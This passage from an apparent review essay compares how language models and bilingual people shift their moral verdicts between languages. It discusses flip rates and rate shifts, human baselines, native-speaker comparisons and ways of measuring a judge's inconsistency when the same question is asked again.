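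The shifts in people and models might also share a cause, which is that norms are easier to access in the language they were learned in. Geipel and colleagues proposed that rules of conduct come to mind less readily in a foreign language because people learned them in their native one. A model may learn some prohibitions mostly from Spanish texts and others mostly from English ones, then apply each more readily in the language where it learned it. Farid and colleagues traced phrases in one model's answers to its training data and found that the matching pages were mostly in the language of the answer. This fits the idea, but it isn't strong evidence because so little of the text matched. Lu Doris Zhang and Jackson Lu, quoted in PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different*, also emphasise that the text used to train models is inherently cultural.

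People who learned a foreign language in class mostly have one set of moral rules, which is harder to access when they use that language. A model might instead have a partly different set for each language, and any of these could be the strictest on a given topic. Each set also might not match what speakers of that language believe. Vicario and colleagues compared one model's civic and moral judgments with two large surveys of values in different countries. The model's answers varied by language, but they did not reproduce the moral differences between the countries.

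Dias Costa (2026) connects the human effect with cognitive load and with how well people can express a moral justification in a second language. If it is harder to explain a refusal in terms of duty than to count lives, people struggling for words might choose by counting lives. Models writing in a weaker language might do the same, but the opposite happened in the one clear example. The Hindi explanations in Farid and colleagues' study were shorter and contained less moral vocabulary than those in other languages, yet they were the most deontological.

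The best-supported shared cause is probably that people and models both make more mistakes in languages they understand less well. Kirova and colleagues found that people with poor comprehension showed less concern for outcomes, and some of the models' flips in Arabic look like misreadings. Such mistakes would explain unstable answers but not a consistent preference for utilitarian ones.

### Comparing the sizes of the shifts

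Human experiments usually report rate shifts, while much of the discussion of models relies on flip rates. In the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, 18 percent of participants using their native language chose to push, compared with 44 percent of those using a foreign language. Each participant answered in only one language, so the experiment can't show how many would have answered differently in the other.

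Push rates of 18 percent in the native language and 44 percent in the foreign one only show that between 26 and 62 percent of people would change their answer. The figure is 26 percent if everyone willing to push in their native language would also push in the foreign one, so that all the changes are from no to yes. It is 62 percent if nobody would push in both languages, so that 18 percent change from yes to no and another 44 percent change from no to yes. In general, if the two rates are *p* and *q*, the flip rate is at least the difference between them and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

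The models show how little the rates alone reveal, because we know both measures for them:

| | Rate in first language | Rate in second language | Rate shift | Limits on the flip rate | Measured flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students pushing, native and foreign | 18% | 44% | 26 points | 26% to 62% | unknown |
| Ernie condemning, English and Chinese | 54.9% | 30.9% | 24 points | 24% to 86% | 36.5% |
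| Qwen3 condemning, English and Chinese | 37.1% | 24.1% | 13 points | 13% to 61% | 23.4% |
| Claude condemning, English and Chinese | 42.7% | 44.8% | 2 points | 2% to 88% | 15.6% |

The three rows for models use the Reddit posts. Claude's verdicts changed on almost a sixth of the posts, but they became harsher on about 9 percent and more lenient on about 7 percent, so the overall rate hardly changed.

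A flip rate can't be validly compared with a rate shift, and doing so can make models look either better or worse than people. Claude's flip rate of 15.6 percent is lower than the students' 26-point shift, which might suggest that Claude is more consistent. But the models' average flip rate of 21 percent is two to four times the 5 to 11 points that the pooled human studies suggest for personal dilemmas, which makes models seem less consistent than people.

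Shifts in rates can at least be compared between models and humans, preferably as odds ratios because the starting rates differ. Averaged over the 13 models, condemnation of the Reddit posters fell from about 40 percent in English to 34 percent in Chinese, which makes the odds of excusing someone 1.29 times as high in Chinese. On the Chinese cases, the ratio was 1.19. The pooled human odds ratios for utilitarian answers were 1.34 in one meta-analysis and about 1.5 in another, so the models' shift is a little smaller. With Google's translations, the ratio for the Reddit posts falls to roughly 1.1. But the model and human figures measure different things, since excusing someone in a family quarrel isn't a utilitarian answer, and unrelated effects can easily be about the same size.

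To compare flip rates, researchers would have to test the same bilinguals in both languages. The Reddit posts might suit this better than the footbridge dilemma, because people who have judged a few dozen quarrels are less likely to remember each verdict. Participants would also need to judge some posts twice in the same language, to measure how often they change their answers without a change of language. Hu and colleagues' participants changed about 6 percent of their answers when they reread a dilemma moments later, and people would probably change more after a week.

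## Whether a human baseline should change how a model's divergence is judged

Even if a model's shift between languages matched the human one in direction, size and cause, it would be unclear whether the shift should be less worrying. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie suggest that the shift they measured "may not be an alignment failure at all", since bilingual people also judge differently in different languages. They add that users would still receive different verdicts without knowing it.

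Spelled out, this mitigating argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Competent people shift their moral verdicts when the language changes.
2. A shift that competent people share is not by itself a defect of values.
3. So a similar shift in a model is not by itself misalignment (a failure to have the values its developers or users intend).

Because the conclusion includes the words "by itself", someone who accepts it can still think that the shift does harm or is a reason to look for misalignment.

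### Whether competent people shift

The obvious objection to the first premise is that the human effect is small and disputed. A reasonable estimate for personal dilemmas was a rise of 5 to 11 percentage points from a starting rate of 20 percent, and the preregistered studies found no reliable effect. A defender can reply that the size of the effect hardly matters. If five people in a hundred would push the man only when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, and those five are otherwise decent and sensible, then the moral judgments of decent and sensible people can shift with the language.

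This reply works, but only for small shifts. Ernie's rate of condemning the Reddit posters fell by 24 percentage points when both languages changed to Chinese, an odds ratio of about 2.7. The pooled human estimates range from about 1.3 for all decisions to 1.8 for personal dilemmas. Even if the human and Ernie figures measured the same thing, most of Ernie's shift would need another justification.

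"Competent" is also ambiguous, because a person can have good values and still read Spanish badly. Several studies found a larger shift in less fluent people. If the effect occurs mostly in people who struggle with the language, it shows what happens to good values when comprehension is poor. A model that reads and writes Spanish well is more like a highly fluent bilingual, who may hardly shift. The human effect would then do least to excuse divergence in the models that handle a language best, although the meta-analyses disagree about how much fluency matters.

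Most of the human evidence also compares different people, while the premise is about what happens to one person. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparing different people can't accurately estimate how far framing in general changes moral judgments, so they tested the same people under four types of framing. Little research on language does this. Flexas and colleagues tested the same people in both languages, but never gave anyone the same dilemma twice.

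Someone defending a model's divergence could appeal to human inconsistency in general, rather than to the effect of language. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people, which found that judgments of which of two actions in a sacrificial dilemma is more moral can reverse when researchers ask for the judgment in a different but equivalent way. This makes it much safer to say that competent people are inconsistent. But ordinary human inconsistency would excuse too much as a defence, because it would cover a model that changed its verdict for any reason.

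### Whether the human shift is a defect

Whether the second premise is true depends on what the human shift is. It could be a bias, an improvement that comes from emotional distance, or a temporary loss of moral capacity.

The foreign-language effect is arguably a bias because it breaks description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should get equivalent judgments. If so, it is still a bias when competent people share it, just as the predictable mistakes most people make about probability are still mistakes.

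Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove human-like biases. One of their examples is a choice between a treatment with 10 percent mortality and one with 90 percent survival. The odds are identical, yet most people prefer the second. But a physician might choose the positive wording because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, in which case the wording gives the patient real information. Dentella and colleagues suggest keeping the biases that work well in practice as one option.

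By that test, a shift that reflects local family customs might be worth keeping, but judging the footbridge dilemma differently in Hindi and English has no obvious benefit.

Dentella and colleagues also point out that removing a bias means choosing what to replace it with. They imagine a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction stays on course, but neither staying on course nor turning is neutral. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to give the same answer to the footbridge dilemma in every language has to decide which answer. Leaving the model alone doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the model then gives some users one answer and others the opposite. The developer could also have the model set out the reasons on both sides in every language, without giving a verdict.

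People who see the shift as an improvement think that strong feelings distort moral judgment and that a foreign language weakens those feelings. In *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable of Moral Thought?*, Dias Costa (2026) describes the support for this view before arguing against it. People using a foreign language show fewer classic decision biases and make less emotional financial choices. However, Vives and colleagues found no such benefit for three other errors, including outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A foreign language therefore doesn't seem to make people more rational in every way.

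The view also treats saving the five as the rational answer, which deontologists deny. Dias Costa argues that emotions can inform moral judgment as well as distort it. She cites patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion. These patients can seem more rational than other people in some situations but have serious trouble with social and moral reasoning.

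Even if the shift is an improvement, that does little to support the mitigating argument. If people judge better in a foreign language, there is still a defect, but it is in their native-language judgment. By analogy, a model trained mostly on English would give worse advice to English speakers.

### Dias Costa's case for a loss of capacity

Dias Costa thinks a foreign language makes people less able to formulate moral reasons. A person needs certain concepts and vocabulary to explain why it is wrong to use a man's body as a brake even when it saves lives, and she may lack them in a language she learned at school. Dias Costa suggests that reasons that are harder to express are also harder to notice, so the person resorts to counting lives.

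Her main evidence is the research that separates concern for outcomes from concern for rules. If both concerns weaken in a foreign language, people are not becoming better utilitarians. She also cites Białek and colleagues' explanation of how weakening both can still produce more utilitarian answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's reluctance to push has a strength of 10 and the wish to save the five a strength of 8. If a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, they become 7.5 and 6. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5 because the same proportional reduction takes more from the stronger inclination.

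However, reducing both strengths by the same proportion can never reverse their order. This person would still refuse to push unless something else, such as a momentary change of mood, outweighed the remaining difference. The explanation therefore works for a population whose answers already vary somewhat at random, because a smaller gap then leads more people to give the opposite answer.

Participants in most of the experiments only choose an answer and don't have to explain it, so the account also depends heavily on the claim that people don't notice reasons they would find hard to express. Nor does it easily explain why the Italian participants showed less concern for rules in Venetian, a language most of them had learned at home before they were five. They may have lacked the vocabulary for discussing torture in Venetian, but they had little difficulty speaking it.

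Dias Costa cites a study by Rokosz and colleagues as indirect support. It found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals but no more sensitive to norms. She infers that arguments about outcomes are easier to put into words. This is plausible, but the study is only loosely comparable, because discussion made people more sensitive to consequences, whereas a foreign language seems to make them less so.

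A better test would examine people's reasons directly. Dias Costa proposes a five-item scheme for scoring how rich a justification is and how much it refers to duties and rights. She predicts that people who find a language harder to process will give thinner justifications even when they choose the same answer, and that a distracting second task will also thin their justifications in their native language. Her paper is theoretical and reports no new data on either prediction.

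If she is right, the premise that the human shift is not a defect of values is true in a narrow sense. A person who pushes the man when the dilemma is in English may value his life as much as ever but judge worse because the relevant reasons are harder to bring to mind.

A model might be similar. Li, Kang and De Bie found that models kept roughly the same moral priorities in Chinese but applied them more leniently. They argue this is encouraging because adjusting a model's threshold for condemning people should be easier than retraining its priorities, though they didn't try either. The distinction could matter a lot to the developer who has to fix the problem, but it matters much less to someone who has just received bad advice.

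Dias Costa also doesn't think institutions should simply accept the human shift. She imagines a hospital ethics committee deciding whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment from a patient whose family speaks little Portuguese. The committee talks in English, with an interpreter for the patient's mother. As time runs short, the discussion narrows to what translates quickly, such as bed-days and probabilities, and the committee hears what the mother says about duty and a promise late and in fragments. When a bilingual clinician restates the mother's reasons in the mother's language before translating them, the committee reopens a question it had thought settled.

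Her recommendations include holding the decisive stage of a discussion in the participant's native language, allowing more time for interpretation, and recording reasons separately from outcomes. If a hospital should take such precautions with competent people, then a model can't be exempt from precautions just because competent people's judgments also shift between languages.

### From bilingual people to models

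The conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that what is acceptable in a bilingual person is acceptable in a model. One reason to doubt this is that someone who asks a model for advice in Hindi is usually a native speaker of Hindi. If she asked a friend or relative instead, they would probably be a native speaker too, and neither would be using a foreign language. A bilingual student reading a trolley problem in English may therefore be the wrong comparison for the model.

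A defender could reply that the comparison should depend on the judge, not on who is asking. If the model learned most of what it knows from English text, it may be more like a foreign doctor who learned Hindi as an adult. That might explain why its verdicts change, but a patient would still have good reason to prefer a doctor whose judgment was equally sound in Hindi. Many people also write to models in English as a foreign language. Their judgments may shift along with the model's, and we can't tell from human studies whether the two shifts would add up or cancel out.

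A model also repeats the same shift for everyone who uses it. If 1,000 people each ask a different bilingual counsellor about the same problem in Hindi, and working in Hindi changes the verdict of 5 percent of counsellors, about 50 people will get different advice because of the language. If all 1,000 ask one model instead, and Hindi reliably flips its verdict on that problem, all of them will get different advice. The model may not flip at all on another problem, so its average rate of change across problems could be the same as the counsellors'. But people are less likely to discover disagreement by comparing the model's answers, which will mostly be the same, than by consulting several counsellors.

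The defender can accept this and say that the number of people affected determines how harmful a shift is, not whether it is a defect of values. That seems right, but a developer could agree that a shift isn't misalignment by itself and still have strong reasons to remove it.

The argument also applies only to a *similar* shift, and a model can share a human bias in a much stronger form. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. The first study, as described in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, used 22 realistic dilemmas, several models including GPT-4, and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Omission bias, the tendency to favour inaction over action, was stronger in the models than in people. The models' answers also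 depended on whether "yes" or "no" meant favouring action, a bias that people did not show. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases remained strong in the models when the researchers used more naturalistic cases.

These results didn't involve a change of language, but they show that a human baseline can count against a model. Human omission bias could at most partly excuse the bias that the models share with people, and it couldn't excuse their yes–no bias.

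### Four standards for a model's divergence

"Compared with people" can mean several things, and a model might also be judged without reference to people at all. Each standard below suits a different purpose:

| Standard | The model does badly if | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No divergence | its verdict changes with the language | cases where language should be irrelevant, such as the footbridge | verdicts also change with trivial rewording |
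| The same bilingual person in two languages | it changes its verdict more than the person does | deciding whether a model could replace a bilingual adviser | hardly anyone has measured it |
| Native speakers of each language | its verdicts differ from theirs | matters on which communities can reasonably differ | the majority can be wrong |
| The judge's own inconsistency in one language | changing the language flips more verdicts than asking again | isolating the effect of language | an erratic judge can do well |

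These standards can conflict. If Arabic and Swedish speakers disagree about divorce, a model that gives the same answer in both languages does not diverge, but its answer must differ from that of at least one group of native speakers.

Ideally, a model would give the same answer to the footbridge dilemma in every language, but requiring this as a pass mark is too strict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. A model that sensitive would fail a test that allowed no changes between languages, even if language had no special influence on it.

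The mitigating argument is best tested by comparing a model with bilingual people who each make judgments in both languages, because its first premise is about them. But researchers would have to decide which bilinguals to test. A model would compare more favorably with people who learned English late and speak it moderately well than with fluent speakers, whose judgments would probably shift less.

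### Native speakers of each language

Comparing a model with native speakers lets us interpret its shifts between languages more generously. A model that judges differently in Japanese may have learned what Japanese people think. Two studies tested whether models' answers match those of the people who speak each language.

Vicario and colleagues took 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study about how far acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion or political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in every language used for the surveys and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted the averages by the share of questionnaires completed in each language.

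The model's answers varied a good deal between languages, but they matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey answers did, mostly because the model's answers in every language on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered around values typical of rich Western democracies. The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and similar acts almost everywhere. Its answers on political violence, however, differed more between countries than people's did.

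Part of the mismatch was unavoidable because twelve of the places in the study, including Mexico and Uruguay, used only Spanish questionnaires. The model's score was therefore the same for all twelve, whatever people there believed. But this doesn't explain why the model's answers in languages used outside the West moved towards Western answers.

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, used a questionnaire in which people rate how well 36 statements describe them. It measures the importance of six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, completed it 100 times in each of eight languages. For six of the languages, Aksoy compared the models' scores with those of 100 people who had answered in the same language.

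No model matched people closely everywhere. The models' scores were closest to people's and most consistent with each other in English, while the gaps were larger in Arabic and Japanese. The models' answers also varied by language. For example, Mistral NeMo's average care score was 3.97 out of 5 across English, French, Spanish and Russian, but 3.13 across Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi.

Both studies used small or old models, so newer ones might do better. Aksoy also asked models how well statements described them, rather than asking them to judge cases. Still, both found that a model's answers can change with the language without coming to match the views of the people who speak it. A developer defending a shift as cultural adaptation would have to show that the answers moved towards those of native speakers. Even then, the defence wouldn't work for every question, since most speakers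 of a language could approve of something cruel.

### Asking the same judge twice

People also change their moral judgments when the language stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had participants judge the same acts in sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Some participants changed their judgment of an act from one occasion to another. In a 2022 post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, also titled *How stable are moral judgments?*, they explain that judgments about these dilemmas were not unusually unstable compared with other measures of moral judgment, so the difficulty of the dilemmas does not seem to explain the changes.

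Any measurement of a language effect should therefore subtract the flips that would have happened anyway. Here is an invented example:

| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Flips when the language changes | 20% | 24% |
| Flips when the same question comes again in the same language | 8% | 18% |
| Excess due to language | 12 points | 6 points |

The person changes her verdict more often than the model, but mostly because she is inconsistent even when the language stays the same. Beyond each one's ordinary inconsistency, switching languages has twice as large an effect on the model as on her. Someone who compared only the first row would conclude that the model was more consistent.

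There is a simple mathematical reason to use this subtraction. Suppose a judge says yes to a case with probability p in one language and q in the other, and that each answer is independent of earlier ones. The chance of a flip between languages is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

When the same question comes twice in one language, the chance of a flip is 2p(1 − p) in the first language and 2q(1 − q) in the second. Subtracting the average of these two chances from the chance of a flip between languages leaves:

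(p − q)²

The excess is therefore the squared change in the probability of a yes, averaged over the cases. If language doesn't change that probability in any case, the excess is zero, even if the judge answers inconsistently. The square root of the excess gives the typical change, which is about 35 percentage points for an excess of 12 points and about 24 for an excess of 6. So although the model's excess is twice the person's, its typical change is only about 1.4 times as large.

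The formula also shows why researchers need to repeat the questions in both languages. Suppose the model's 8 percent came from English alone, and it flipped 24 percent of the time when asked twice in Hindi. The average would be 16 percent, and the excess would be only 4 points, less than the person's. Much of what looked like an effect of language would be the model's general inconsistency in Hindi.

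People remember what they said, so their answers won't be fully independent. Researchers should therefore leave the same interval between questions whether or not the language changes.

Studies of kidney allocation offer a useful design. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), 30 people in one experiment and 82 in another chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some cases came up in every session. In a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), the patients differed in eight ways, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The same six cases came up twice in every session, which helps to separate momentary inconsistency from a lasting change of mind. A study of language could repeat each case twice in each language, then return to the first language later to see whether the original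 verdicts returned.

For a model, a paraphrase in the same language would be a fairer comparison than an exact repeat of the question, because a translation changes the wording too. At the setting that Li, Kang and De Bie used, an exact repeat would usually produce the same verdict, so the repetition rate would be close to zero and the whole flip rate would seem to be due to language.

The form of the answer needs similar care. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials that varied the question's wording and the answers' order and labels. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their position. This qualifies Cheung and colleagues' findings, since such a bias may have little to do with a model's moral view. But several of the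 newest models seemed unbiased on the usual test, which reverses the question, only because opposite biases cancelled out.

A model could be more inclined to say "yes" or "no" in some languages than in others, which would look like a moral shift. To reduce this problem, Huang had the models state their decisions in their own words and used a separate model to record which option they had chosen. Two model families used for this scoring agreed on 99.3 percent of the decisions that both scored.

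Correcting for repetition isolates the effect of language, but it doesn't make the remaining inconsistency harmless. A client of the person in the invented example would still face a 24 percent chance of a different verdict in another language. Reporting both the flip rate and the excess would be best, because a model judged only on the excess could improve its score by becoming more erratic in each language.

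### What a human baseline should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models in chemistry and biology, contains guidance on human baselines that also applies here. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They should also describe the test conditions, such as what resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. They should justify summarising the human results with anything other than an average or the measure they used for the model. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

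For moral judgments in two languages, the relevant qualifications would include when people learned each language and how well they understand it, preferably measured by an objective test. The conditions would include the interval between questions and whether anyone saw the same case twice. The guidance on summary measures would also discourage comparing a model's flip rate with a human rate shift.

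Li, Kang and De Bie report that 12 of the 13 models were more lenient than people on the Reddit posts, and that all 13 were on the Chinese cases. These comparisons depend on how the human baselines were built. The Reddit baseline of 54 percent comes from people who chose to comment on a forum, and the researchers acknowledge that these commenters are not a representative sample. For the Chinese cases, the researchers got the 50 percent baseline by converting the answers marked as right in the original multiple-choice questions into verdicts, which may not show how ordinary people would judge the rewritten stories.

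Neither baseline includes people who judged the same cases in both languages. Comparing models with these baselines can therefore suggest that models are lenient, but it can't indicate whether models shift more between languages than people do.

In chemistry, an expert is the obvious baseline, but it is much less clear who is qualified to judge whether pushing the man is wrong. We could learn how people judge from a large, representative sample of bilinguals, but not how a model should.

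### Explaining, tolerating and excusing

A human baseline can help explain a model's shift, set a tolerance for it, or excuse it, and each of these uses needs different evidence.

The human research is most helpful for suggesting why a model's moral judgments might shift between languages. The model may have misunderstood the story, applied rules less readily in some languages, or only become more or less severe overall. Researchers can check for each of these even if the human effect is much smaller than the model's. But whether a shift is acceptable doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain it.

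To set a tolerance, researchers need human and model results on the same cases, with the same measure. In the invented example, the model would pass a rule that it may flip no more often than a person does, at 20 percent against 24. It would fail if the rule applied only to the excess flips due to language, at 12 points against 6. Researchers also need a reason to think that the human level is good enough. It might be if the alternative to the model is a bilingual counsellor who would shift just as much. But the limit should probably be stricter for a model that gives the same advice to millions of people. Li, Kang and De Bie argue that acceptable levels depend on the setting, because consistency is essential for safety in some settings while local adaptation is better in others.

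The human baseline is hardest to defend when it is used to excuse a model's shift in judgment between languages. We excuse a person who judges differently in a foreign language because she probably doesn't know she is doing it and couldn't easily stop. But a developer can give a model thousands of cases in both languages before releasing it, measure how many verdicts change, and then correct the model or warn its users.
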